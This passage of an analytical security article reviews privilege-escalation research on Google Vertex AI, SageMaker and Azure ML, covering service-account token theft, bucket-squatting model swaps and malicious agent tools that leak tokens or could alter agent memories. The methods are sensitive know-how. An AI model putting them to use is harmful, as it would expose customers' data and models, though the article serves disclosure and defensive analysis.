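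Google's console showed a link to a command line on the head node. Anyone with permission to list and view these clusters could click it and get root access, meaning full control of the machine. Google's ready-made Vertex AI Viewer role includes both permissions. The user could then request the service agent's token from the metadata service and use it to read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data.

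This attack needs less access than the one in 2024. The analyst who queried the payroll table through a custom job had permission to run code, while an auditor with the Viewer role is supposed to have only read access. However, the attack works only in projects that have a Ray cluster.

ModeLeak left open whether an attacker could use the service agent to get tokens for more powerful accounts. In the same test, Shparaga and Hasson found that the token's OAuth scopes blocked such requests even though the agent's role allowed them.

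The scope limits may depend on which type of machine the user chooses. In the abstract of their 2025 talk, Balassiano and Shaty claimed to have taken "full control over an entire Tenant Project", whereas the account in their second 2024 attack had read-only access. The abstract gives no method. According to a machine-written summary of their recorded talk, which may be inaccurate, they started with a custom job, got around the scope limits by switching to a different type of machine, and gained control of the tenant project.

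The summary is worth following up, but it isn't firm evidence. We may not learn much from the talk about the platform after the 2024 fixes, because it drew on the same research as ModeLeak and the researchers may have taken over the tenant project before Google changed anything.

The Ray attack is better evidence because it shows that the Custom Code Service Agent still had broad access to a project's data more than a year after ModeLeak. Whatever Google did about the first weakness did not permanently remove that access. In June 2026, Google Cloud's guide to custom service accounts still named this account as the default for custom jobs.

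Together, these facts suggest that someone with permission to start custom jobs can still read data they have no permission to open. They do not prove it, because Shparaga and Hasson used a Ray cluster, and Google may have restricted the tokens that custom jobs receive. A test with only the permission that Unit 42 used in 2024 would settle this, but nobody has published one.

### The account that serves models

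In *Pickle in the Middle*, Unit 42 described an attacker who needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attacker had no access to the victim's project and did not have to persuade anyone to import a stranger's model.

The weakness was in Google's Python library for Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, the library used a default name based on the project's ID and region. No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, so an attacker could claim the default name by creating a bucket first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, and uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket.

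The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Vertex AI read it. In Unit 42's test, a program replaced the file in about 1.4 seconds. The customer saw nothing unusual and later deployed the replacement, which ran the attacker's code as it loaded.

The attack failed if the customer already owned the default bucket in that region or had specified a different one. Where it worked, a policy of using only the customer's own models would not have helped, because the attacker replaced one of those models. Checking the model before upload would not have helped either.

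As in the 2024 research, the malicious model ran as the online-prediction account once deployed. The researchers could again read the files of other deployments in the tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. They could also list the names of BigQuery tables in the customer project and see who had access to the datasets, though they do not report reading the tables' contents. ModeLeak did not describe any access from this account to the customer project.

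This result is the strongest evidence that the 2024 fixes were incomplete or did not last. By March 2026, in Unit 42's test environment, one deployed model could again copy another. This was the central finding of the second 2024 attack, and Unit 42 had written that Google's fixes eliminated the problem.

Unit 42 does not explain the discrepancy. Google may have closed the route into Kubernetes in 2024 but left the storage buckets readable, or a later change to the platform may have restored access. The researchers do not report trying to copy adapters, download other teams' container images or get credentials for the clusters this time, so Google's fixes for those attacks may still work.

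Unit 42 reported the upload flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google rated it at the highest severity within five days. Version 1.144.0 of the library, released on 31 March, added random characters to the default bucket name. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, made the library check who owns the bucket.

Both fixes stop an attacker from swapping the model during the upload, but neither limits what the online-prediction account can read once a malicious model is running. Unit 42 mentions no change to the account's permissions, though Google may have narrowed them without announcing it. If it hasn't, a malicious model that arrives by another route can still copy the models deployed alongside it.

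Google had fixed a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-2473, shortly before, in version 1.133.0 of the library. The flaw involved predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for comparing training runs, and Google Cloud published a bulletin on it on 20 February 2026. Amiad's *Kicking the Bucket* describes what appears to be the same flaw. The default bucket name it gives follows the pattern that Unit 42 later found in the upload feature of versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0.

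Google had apparently corrected one feature and overlooked another that built the name the same way. Its response to ModeLeak may have been equally narrow, though the library flaws don't prove that. Unit 42 found the second flaw with help from a large language model, which searched the code for suspicious patterns much faster than the researchers could have. Google could run the same kind of search after each fix.

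### The account that runs AI agents

ModeLeak did not cover AI agents, programs in which a language model decides when to run pieces of code called tools. By default, Vertex AI's Agent Engine ran agents under another identity with broad permissions, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. Two teams separately got into this account, so its access to customers' storage is the best confirmed of the later findings.

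For *Double Agents*, Unit 42 deployed an agent with a tool that requested the account's token and returned it. The token let the researchers read every storage bucket in the customer project. Shparaga and Hasson started with permission to update an existing agent and hid their code in a currency conversion tool. They needed no storage permissions in the victim's project, because Vertex AI accepted the new code from a public bucket in any account.

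According to Shparaga and Hasson, the account could also read users' chats with agents and the memories that agents keep between conversations. The permissions they list would also let an attacker change those memories. A bank's support agent could then give customers false information long after the attacker had left, though the researchers do not report testing this.

As in 2024, Unit 42 downloaded restricted container images from Google's repositories. This time the researchers identified the images as the core software of the agent service, and they could list other images they had not known about. Reading the images might help an attacker find more flaws, but changing them would be far worse, since many customers may run the same software. Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from altering production images, but the researchers do not describe testing this.

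In response, Google documented more clearly how Vertex AI uses accounts and recommended that customers run agents under custom service accounts. It also changed how its development kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default account's permissions.

The security company Varonis found a similar problem in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots. All the agents in a project ran custom code in one shared environment that had excessive permissions, according to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026). Someone who could edit one agent could overwrite shared files and potentially control all the others. "Infection" would describe this flaw better than it describes ModeLeak. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026.

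### Whether the problem is Google's alone

IBM X-Force Red is a team that tests companies' defenses by attacking them. Its paper *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, showed how to steal models or training data from Vertex AI, BigML and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning.

In later tests, researchers stole an engineer's access token from a workstation and used it to export the Vertex AI models that the engineer could already access. The result resembled ModeLeak's, but the cause was different because the platform gave the researchers no permissions beyond the engineer's own. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins extended the work to Amazon SageMaker, where stealing a model required credentials that could already read both SageMaker and the storage behind it. This research shows how much an attacker can do with a stolen login, but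 it is little help in deciding whether other platforms have overly powerful default accounts.

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reported that Amazon SageMaker's quick setup created a default role with permission to read and write every storage bucket in a customer's account. The researchers imported a malicious model into SageMaker, and the model's code altered scripts belonging to another Amazon service. This attack went further than ModeLeak's malicious model, which could not change anything.

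Orca Security found that a user who could only edit files in Azure Machine Learning's storage could replace scripts that the platform later ran with greater permissions. Under a default setting, the code could act as whoever had created the machine it ran on. In the test, that person owned the Azure subscription, and the researcher used the flaw to make the low-privilege user an owner too. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes another flaw, since fixed, that closely resembles the Ray attack and let someone with the Reader role run code in other people's notebooks.

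All three large cloud providers therefore share the same basic design. Nobody has run the same tests on each of them, so these reports cannot show whose defaults were the most dangerous.

Amazon and Microsoft defended their designs in much the same words as Google. Amazon described the services as "operating as expected", and Microsoft told Orca that the behaviour was intended. Both then changed their products. Amazon limited SageMaker's default role to the buckets created during setup and emailed affected customers about their existing roles. Microsoft made scheduled jobs run from a saved copy of the code, so editing the stored scripts no longer affects them.

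### Flaw or documented behaviour

The security companies treat broad default permissions as a flaw in themselves. Google's "working as intended" reply is public only because Shparaga and Hasson quoted it. Google Cloud's customer documentation supports a fuller defense, because it describes both the broad defaults and the custom accounts that can replace them. On this view, anyone allowed to run code is also allowed to use the code's account, and an administrator who wants something stricter can set it up.

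Unit 42 objects that the security implications of a documented behaviour "may not be immediately obvious". Many administrators will keep the default, especially if everything works.

Google's defense is reasonable for custom jobs, since customers can read about the account and replace it. It is much weaker for the Ray attack, because a user with the Viewer role would still have had full control of a machine even if the customer had given the Ray cluster a custom account with fewer permissions.

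The defense hardly applies to the online-prediction account. The account's ability to read other deployments' models is not documented, and only customers who had already chosen a custom account might have avoided it.

Google seems to act fastest when a flaw lets one customer attack another. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) describes a flaw in the platform's notebook service that let an attacker steal the credentials of a user at another company if that user clicked a button. Google accepted the report within ten days, paid a bounty and fixed the flaw by 17 February 2026, less than three months after Tenable reported it. CVE-2026-2473 and the upload flaw also crossed the boundary between customers.

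Google relied more on documentation in response to the Ray and AI-agent attacks, which stayed within one customer's project. This is only a tendency, since ModeLeak and the Dialogflow CX flaw also stayed within one project and Google fixed both. Google may consider some of these permissions necessary and others a mistake, but it has not published criteria for telling them apart.

The security companies sell protection against vulnerabilities, so they have reason to prefer the word "vulnerability", and others repeat it. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) called XM Cyber's findings a high-severity vulnerability, although Shparaga and Hasson had given no severity rating and Google had not agreed that anything needed fixing.

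Google has meanwhile begun to offer an alternative to broad shared accounts by letting each AI agent have its own identity, which Google Cloud says workloads do not share by default. A company could then give one agent access to a bucket without giving every other agent the same access. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* still recommended the feature for test environments only. Google's list of services that support it includes the agent platform but not custom training jobs or prediction endpoints, where the two ModeLeak attacks took place.
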